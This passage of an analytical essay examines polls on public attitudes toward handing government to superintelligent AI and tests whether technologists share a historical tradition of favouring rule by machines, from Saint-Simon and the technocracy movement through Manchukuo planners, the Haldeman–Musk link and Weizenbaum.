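Blue Rose Research surveyed people after the debate about handing government over to machines had reached the newspapers. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 67 per cent viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions. Forty-five per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist, and 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

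The results depend a lot on which question was asked. At least 9 per cent of the sample (68 minus 59) wanted humans to make every major decision but did not reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. They may have been unsure, or disliked the idea but found it bearable. At least 14 per cent rejected AI rule but did not want to rule out superintelligent agents. They may want very capable machines that work for someone.

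Some of the poll's questions described a kind ruler. Koenfucius (2026) mentions one in *Rule by AI*, an imagined job interview in which the blogger asks Claude how it would govern. The question described a blissful life as well-cared-for "pet dogs", with no material worries and little control, and two thirds of respondents rejected it. Claude also says that six in ten rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm, though this is Claude's paraphrase rather than the pollster's wording. If it is accurate, most respondents rejected AI rule even when it went well. Teslo draws the same conclusion from the poll as a whole.

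But a pollster can only ask respondents to assume that an AI is benevolent. Respondents who don't believe it will answer about the AI they expect. The poll therefore can't distinguish people who object to being ruled by a machine from people who don't think the machine would be benevolent.

American opinion also looks steady. In 2021, 60 per cent of Americans opposed giving an AI some seats in Congress. In 2026, 59 per cent rejected a world run by superintelligence, a far more drastic proposal. Opinion may have softened, or many people may be reporting how they feel about AI and paying little attention to how much power it would have.

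The majority is larger when the question is about control in general. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in an October poll for the Associated Press called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half said it about promoting innovation. People can call human control important without giving anything up, though, and a handoverist who wants safeguards until the AI has proved itself could agree too. The same poll found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly.

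Technologists can share the public's dislike of a future and still expect it. Teslo quotes Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who predicts that nearly everyone will become permanently unemployable and depend on government welfare. In the Blue Rose poll, 65 per cent rejected a world without work and 20 per cent welcomed it. Lin said, "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," and added that he lived in a bubble and would not meet those people.

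### The same question for both groups

Williams cites Teslo both for handover's popularity in AI circles and for the public's dislike of it, but the two figures do not support the contrast. If 59 per cent of Americans reject a world run by superintelligent AI, 41 per cent either accept it or are unsure. Teslo estimates support in the AI safety community at 30 to 40 per cent. These figures can't show whether the public or the specialists are keener on machine rule, because one comes from a poll in which people could be undecided, and the other from an observer's impression of who holds "some version" of a view.

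A proper comparison would give technologists and the public the same scenarios. These might include an AI that drafts laws for parliament to accept or reject, an AI that holds a fifth of the seats, and an AI that has the final say and cannot be removed by any procedure. Each scenario would have to state who set the AI's goals. Researchers would ask separately whether people want the scenario to happen and whether they expect it to, so that those who expect it but oppose it are not counted as supporters. Laboratory employees would need a guarantee of anonymity, since their employers have publicly taken sides.

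The researchers would also have to allow for age. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of people under 45 and 40 per cent of older people support some form of AI government, whatever their job. If half the public is under 45, its support is 50 per cent. If nine in ten laboratory employees are under 45, their support is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 per cent. The technologists would be eight points more favourable to machine rule than the public, but only because they were younger.

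## Whether the cases form one tradition

The surveys leave the question open, so the case that technologists have a tradition of favouring rule by machines has to come from history. Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, makes the fullest recent case in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026). She defines the Artificial State as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations" (quoted in Szalai, *Rule by automation*, 2026).

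### Lepore's long history

Kavenna's *The Ghost in the Machine* identifies two assumptions that Lepore considers fundamental to the Artificial State: that the universe is a machine whose laws people can discover and use for prediction, and that machines determine the course of history. Lepore traces such ideas across several centuries, and Yu Bingxia (2026), in *人造国家*, lists many of her examples. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes described the state as an "artificial man". In 1725 the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson published a formula for virtue. The US census of 1950 used an early computer, and around 1960 a company called Simulmatics built a "people machine" to predict how voters would behave. Lepore also includes the technocracy movement and Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger who wants a monarch to run the United States like a chief executive.

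Hutcheson scored a person's character by taking the good the person does, correcting it for self-interest and dividing it by the person's ability to do good. Suppose a rich man and a poor man each do 10 units of good, and their abilities are 10 and 2. The rich man scores 1 and the poor man 5. If the poor man also expected to gain 4 units for himself, his score falls to (10 − 4) ÷ 2 = 3. Hutcheson used the scores only to compare characters and gave nobody the power to act on them, although the method closely resembles rating citizens by formula. A tradition that included everyone who applied arithmetic to human affairs would be too broad, because it would include insurance clerks.

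Lepore told Hedges (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, that there is "a very long history of fantasies of rule by machine", but that government by machine came about largely "by accident and happenstance" in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. She thinks the deliberate project of replacing democratic states began only in this century, with a few men who run huge corporations. In an interview with Kane, *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she separates that project from tabulating machines and social security numbers, which are just how modern governments work.

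Her account is more careful than some summaries of it. The Kirkus review of *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* calls the step from the technocracy movement to today's billionaires "a short hop", but about ninety years separate the two, and someone would have had to pass the idea on during that time.

Reviewers have mostly disputed Lepore's method and her remedies. Book Marks, which collects excerpts from reviews, quotes the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's complaint that she offers "selective narrative history" and neglects institutions. This matters here because a historian who chooses examples for their similarity will find them similar. Szalai thinks Lepore is sentimental about the democracy that machines are replacing, and doubts that technology billionaires would do less harm if they read novels more carefully. Cummins, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, finds the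 predicted fall "much more of a hope than a certainty". Mintz (2026), in *History Without a Master Key*, observes that Lepore's work in general offers no single causal mechanism, which makes her history hard to refute and hard to use as proof that one thing led to another.

### The Californian Ideology

*The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) is the best-known account of what Silicon Valley believes. It describes a loose alliance of writers, hackers, capitalists and artists who combined the hippies' dislike of authority with free-market economics. They shared a belief that technology would bring freedom by itself. In the free-market version, existing power structures would "wither away", individuals would deal with each other through software, and engineers would supply tools such as encryption and digital money. This is also a good description of the blockchain programmers,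 some of whom came twenty years later. Barbrook and Cameron objected that American taxpayers had paid for most of the internet, and for California's roads, universities and irrigation.

In *Taking the Politics of Technology Seriously*, Vagle presents the Californian Ideology as an updated technocracy and places Saint-Simon and Comte earlier in the same line. He does not show who learned what from whom. The Californians' aims also conflict with Howard Scott's as sharply as the blockchain programmers' do.

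Barbrook does not treat the ideology as an old one either. He told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that its mixture of hippies and free-market economics "could only have happened in 1990's California". He also said that he and Cameron were too busy to do research in the Bay Area and relied on books, magazines and the internet. Their essay is therefore better evidence of what *Wired* magazine printed than of what programmers thought. The essay's phrase "wither away" is the usual English for what Engels said would happen to the state. Barbrook and Cameron took their title from *The German Ideology* by Marx and Engels, so this echo of the nineteenth century probably comes from their own reading, not from the people they describe.

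The label has since spread. Barbrook recalled being slightly annoyed when he first saw someone use it without citing the essay, before deciding that this was what success meant. Tech Policy Press' *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology Is Alive and Well* applies it to "a sort of authoritarian capitalism". The label first described people who wanted hardly any government, and it is now also used for people whose critics accuse them of wanting too much power.

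### Japan's wartime planners

Janis Mimura's *Planning for Empire* (2011) offers stronger evidence for a tradition. Mimura, a historian of Japan, studied the "reform bureaucrats", officials who in the 1930s wanted expert planning to replace both party politics and free-market business. They were able to try this in Manchukuo, the puppet state Japan's army set up in north-east China in 1932, where they had no parliament to persuade. Kishi Nobusuke, an official from the commerce ministry, directed much of Manchukuo's industrial policy from 1936 to 1939, including a five-year plan.

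The planners learned from abroad. Kishi went to Berlin in 1930 to study how German industry was reorganising itself, and he and his colleagues took a close interest in Soviet planning, although they detested communism. They applied their methods at home, for example through a 1938 law that let shareholders keep their stake in the electricity industry but gave its management to the state. Mimura calls the system techno-fascism.

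Ideas about expert planning crossed borders, even between enemies. But many of the reform bureaucrats had studied law, not engineering, and the empire and its army set the goals. Manchukuo's mines depended heavily on forced Chinese labour, and the plan's objectives took no account of the harm to those workers. Kishi became Japan's prime minister in 1957.

### Joshua Haldeman and Elon Musk

People who connect the technocracy movement with Silicon Valley usually mention Elon Musk's grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, who led the Canadian movement in its later years. Lepore (2025), in *The Failed Ideas That Drive Elon Musk*, reports that a Vancouver court convicted him after the 1940 ban on the movement, whereas Argyle's history mentions only an acquittal. He later became national chairman of the Social Credit Party, and in 1950 he moved to South Africa, where he wrote pamphlets defending apartheid.

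Lepore lists many parallels between Musk and technocrats such as Haldeman. Technocrats used numbers as names, and Musk has a son called X Æ A-12. Haldeman wrote, "We don't need banks, bandits or bastards", and Musk founded a company, X.com, to transform banking. Haldeman wanted a "watchdog financial agency" to fight waste, and Musk led the cost-cutting at DOGE. Haldeman believed that newspapers and professors were conditioning people's minds, and Musk fights what he calls the woke mind virus.

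Some of these parallels do not hold. The technocrats wanted to abolish money and give every adult the same income, whereas Musk's company made money easier to send and he became the world's richest man. Haldeman's watchdog and his theory of mind conditioning come from his South African pamphlets, which he wrote years after leaving Technocracy. Even if Musk had read all of them, they would not show that he inherited the movement's programme.

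Haldeman also died in January 1974, when Musk was two. If Musk picked up his grandfather's ideas, he must have learned them from relatives or papers. Lepore offers some evidence that he could have. Musk stayed with family in Saskatchewan after he left South Africa in 1989, and not long afterwards his uncle Scott Haldeman wrote an article praising Joshua's "national and international stature as a political economist". This shows that the family was proud of Joshua, but not that anyone explained energy certificates to Musk or that he liked them.

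In 2019 Musk tweeted about building a "Martian Technocracy". But in 2016 he had said that a government on Mars would most likely be a direct democracy, in which people vote on the laws themselves, and Scott would have strongly opposed that. The tweet was a joke and the earlier remark was a forecast, so they are weak evidence either way.

Comparing Musk with similar people who had different grandparents would help show whether his views came from his family. Lepore calls Musk's outlook "Silicon Valley's reigning ideology" and gives the investor Marc Andreessen as another example. If Andreessen reached similar views without a technocrat in the family, Musk could have done so too, though Lepore does not draw this conclusion.

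Lepore wrote only that many of Musk's ideas "resemble" his grandfather's. Within three weeks, WVTF's *New ideas or a revival of his grandfather's discredited movement* (2025) made the far stronger claim that much of Musk's philosophy "is taken from" Haldeman's thinking.

### The links one by one

In the table below, "shown" means that documents or first-hand accounts record the contact and what was passed on. "Plausible" means that people had a good opportunity to learn from each other. "Asserted" means that someone claims a connection without evidence that the idea travelled.

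| Link | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Saint-Simon to his followers | They worked with him, published him and required one another to read Comte | Shown |
| Saint-Simonians to Engels | Books and friends could have told him of the doctrine, but the source of his wording is unknown | Plausible |
| Saint-Simon to the technocracy movement | Later writers put them in one line | Asserted |
| Veblen to Howard Scott | They belonged to the same small group, but Scott claimed independence | Plausible |
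| German and Soviet planning to Japan | Japanese officials studied both | Shown |
| Wiener to Soviet cyberneticians | They read his book in classified libraries and defended it in print | Shown |
| Wiener's circle to Beer, and Beer to Flores | Beer's books and Flores's letter | Shown |
| Dutch mathematicians to Song Jian | Participants on both sides remember it | Shown |
| Extropians to blockchain and the AI debate | Magazine articles and a shared mailing list | Shown |
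| Technocracy to technology leaders, through science fiction | Writers liked the movement, and the leaders read science fiction as boys | Plausible |
| Haldeman to Musk | Kinship and family pride | Asserted |

The Extropians were a small group of futurists whose magazine published an article on smart contracts by Nick Szabo, who coined the term. In the 1990s Szabo took part in their mailing list, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two of the people who started the argument about superintelligent rulers. This overlap is the best evidence of a continuing tradition behind the recent cases, although the group's members disagreed about the goal. Szabo wanted rules that no central authority could bend, while Bostrom described a single authority that nobody could challenge.

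Science fiction is the most promising link between the technocrats of the 1930s and today's technologists. The Brooklyn Rail notes that Hugo Gernsback, who coined the term "science fiction", wrote for the technocrats' journal in 1933, and that Ray Bradbury called technocracy "all the hopes and dreams of science fiction". Lepore told Hedges that Musk, Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Sam Altman speak fondly of reading Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein as boys, but she argues that they misread these books. Musk, for example, names Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as a great influence, but she considers it an attack on the very rich. If she is right, Musk did not get his politics from Adams. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute traces today's hopes about AI only as far back as the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that machines would soon surpass people and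 transform human life.

A striking resemblance can also have an ordinary explanation. The investor Balaji Srinivasan wants technology workers to form a loyal "gray" tribe with matching clothes, and the Brooklyn Rail calls this "ridiculously on the nose", since grey was the technocrats' colour. But Scott Alexander had used the term "Grey Tribe" in 2014 for people who fit neither the red nor the blue side of American politics, and his term is a likelier source for Srinivasan's "gray" than a technocrat parade in 1940.

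The links shown fall into three separate groups: Saint-Simon's school, the cyberneticians, and the Extropians and their successors. Song belongs with the cyberneticians because his patron, Qian Xuesen, had published the textbook *Engineering Cybernetics* in 1954. No document connects Saint-Simon's school to Scott, or Scott to Wiener.

The links often passed on a technique. Wiener's Soviet readers adopted his theory of feedback but not his doubts, and the Dutch mathematicians gave Song a method, not a political programme. In both cases, the technique spread without a preference for rule by machines.

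### Four explanations that need no tradition

Engineers may propose similar things because they train in similar ways. A student told to design the lightest bridge that will carry forty tonnes is marked on the design, not on whether the town needs a bridge. After several years of this, engineers may see a country as another problem to solve. If training is the explanation, engineers who have never heard of each other should make the same proposal and omit the same thing, the choice of goal. Both the Technate and the instruction about "munchable" contracts omit it. But Wiener had much the same training as the people he criticised, and neither Saint-Simon nor Edi Rama was an engineer.

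Edwin Layton, a historian of technology, emphasised professional ambition in *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971). The number of American engineers grew from about 7,000 in 1880 to 136,000 in 1920, and most of them worked for companies whose managers could overrule them. Some reformers responded that engineers were logical and impartial, and therefore fit to lead society. If Layton is right, members of a profession will claim the right to rule most loudly when the profession is growing but they still take orders, and they will ask for jobs for people like themselves. This fits 1919 very well. It also fits 1933, when the established engineering societies had a reputation to protect and disowned Scott. It poorly explains proposals to hand government to AI, because the engineers would lose their jobs too.

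Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt formulas when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed elaborate calculations of the costs and benefits of dams because railways, power companies and rival agencies kept challenging its projects. French state engineers, who knew at least as much economics, could rely more on their own judgement because they had less to fear from outsiders. If Porter is right, weak or suspect governments will want formulas most, whatever technologists prefer. Albania fits this pattern closely, since Rama promised an incorruptible machine while under pressure to reduce corruption. Song's equations also appealed to a Party that the Cultural Revolution had discredited. The Soviet ministries, which were secure and had a lot to hide, fought the network that would have measured them.

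James C. Scott, a political scientist unrelated to Howard Scott, called a society legible if officials can read it from a distance. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he described how rulers imposed fixed surnames, standard weights and land registers, which made it easier to tax and conscript people but left out much of what local people knew. He thought disaster followed when such a state also had confident planners, the power to force their plans through, and a public too weak to resist. His account predicts numbered districts, personal records and bad local mistakes wherever planners govern, and the Technate's rectangles and certificates fit it closely. It also predicts that the worst harm will come where people cannot refuse, as in Manchukuo and in China in 1983. It explains less about programmers who wanted to escape the state.

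Much of Lepore's evidence supports James Scott's account as well as it supports hers. Officials ordered the censuses and identity numbers because they had to find and count people, and they would have wanted them even if no technologist had ever hoped to rule.

None of these explanations covers every case. Training explains why technologists overlook the choice of goals, ambition explains why some of them ask for power, and suspicion and legibility explain why governments sometimes listen. Together they account for most of the similarities between the cases without assuming that anyone had read Saint-Simon.

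### The technologists who refused

A list of technologists who wanted rule by machines does not show how many did not. If one engineer in fifty favours it, a country with 100,000 engineers has 2,000 advocates. That is enough to fill a history book in every generation, even though 98 per cent of the profession do not share their view.

Joseph Weizenbaum belongs on the other list. He was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose family had fled Nazi Germany. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed statements into questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it, and some psychiatrists thought that such programs might one day treat patients. This horrified him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do certain things even if they can.

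Weizenbaum's argument depends on a distinction between deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, and choosing, which takes the judgement of someone who has lived a human life. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, had asked what a judge knows that we could not tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought the question obscene. He believed that a judge who sends a man to prison should be able to understand what prison would mean to him, and that no amount of data could replace that understanding. A defendant who faces a prejudiced judge might still prefer the computer. But Weizenbaum's objection, unlike Samuel's confidence that programmers would stay in control, does not weaken as the machines improve.

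Wiener and Sahil Lavingia belong with Weizenbaum among the technologists who resisted rule by machines. A history of that resistance would be about as easy to write as a history of technologists' support for machine rule, and its cases might be more closely connected.

### The verdict on the four tests

Frohnen's *Tradition, Habit, and Social Interaction* summarises the political theorist Mark Bevir's view that historians construct traditions by tracing connections outwards from whatever they want to explain. If Bevir is right, Lepore's tradition is not suspect just because she assembled it, but the connections she traces must still exist and concern the same idea.

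**The cases share a claim only loosely.** Saint-Simon, Howard Scott and some of the Soviet cyberneticians all thought that competent people could work out most public decisions once society had a purpose. But this is a claim about experts, and they did not propose giving a machine the last word. The DAO's investors kept the vote, Beer wanted factories to manage themselves, and Song advised a Party that kept all its power. None of the earlier plans matches the most extreme of Alexander's five versions, in which AI also chooses the goals.

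The cases do not meet the criterion of sharing the same reasons. Scott thought machines had made money obsolete. Viktor Glushkov thought the economy needed more arithmetic than people could do. The blockchain programmers distrusted banks and courts, Rama promised to end bribery, and some people who would accept AI rule mainly fear extinction. Dislike of politicians' arbitrary decisions comes up often, from Saint-Simon onwards, but many voters share it, so it does not distinguish these cases.

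**The cases meet the test of transmission within groups, but not between them.** Saint-Simon's school, cybernetics and the circle around the Extropians each have a documented history of teaching and reading, and Veblen and Scott probably make a fourth group. One could fairly call each group a tradition, though cybernetics passed on its methods more reliably than its political aims. The evidence doesn't show that the groups form a single tradition.

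**The criterion that later people see themselves as heirs is not met across the whole series.** Saint-Simon's followers revered him, and Flores wrote to Beer as an admirer. But the names of Alexander's five versions point to Atatürk, minimal government and religion rather than to the Technate. Andreessen does claim an ancestor, as Lepore points out. He cites Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian poet who glorified speed and violence in 1909 and later co-wrote a fascist manifesto, but Marinetti is outside the supposed tradition. The Brooklyn Rail, which argues that Silicon Valley has revived technocracy's old ideas, concedes that today's technology elite "may not even know of the old technocracy movement".
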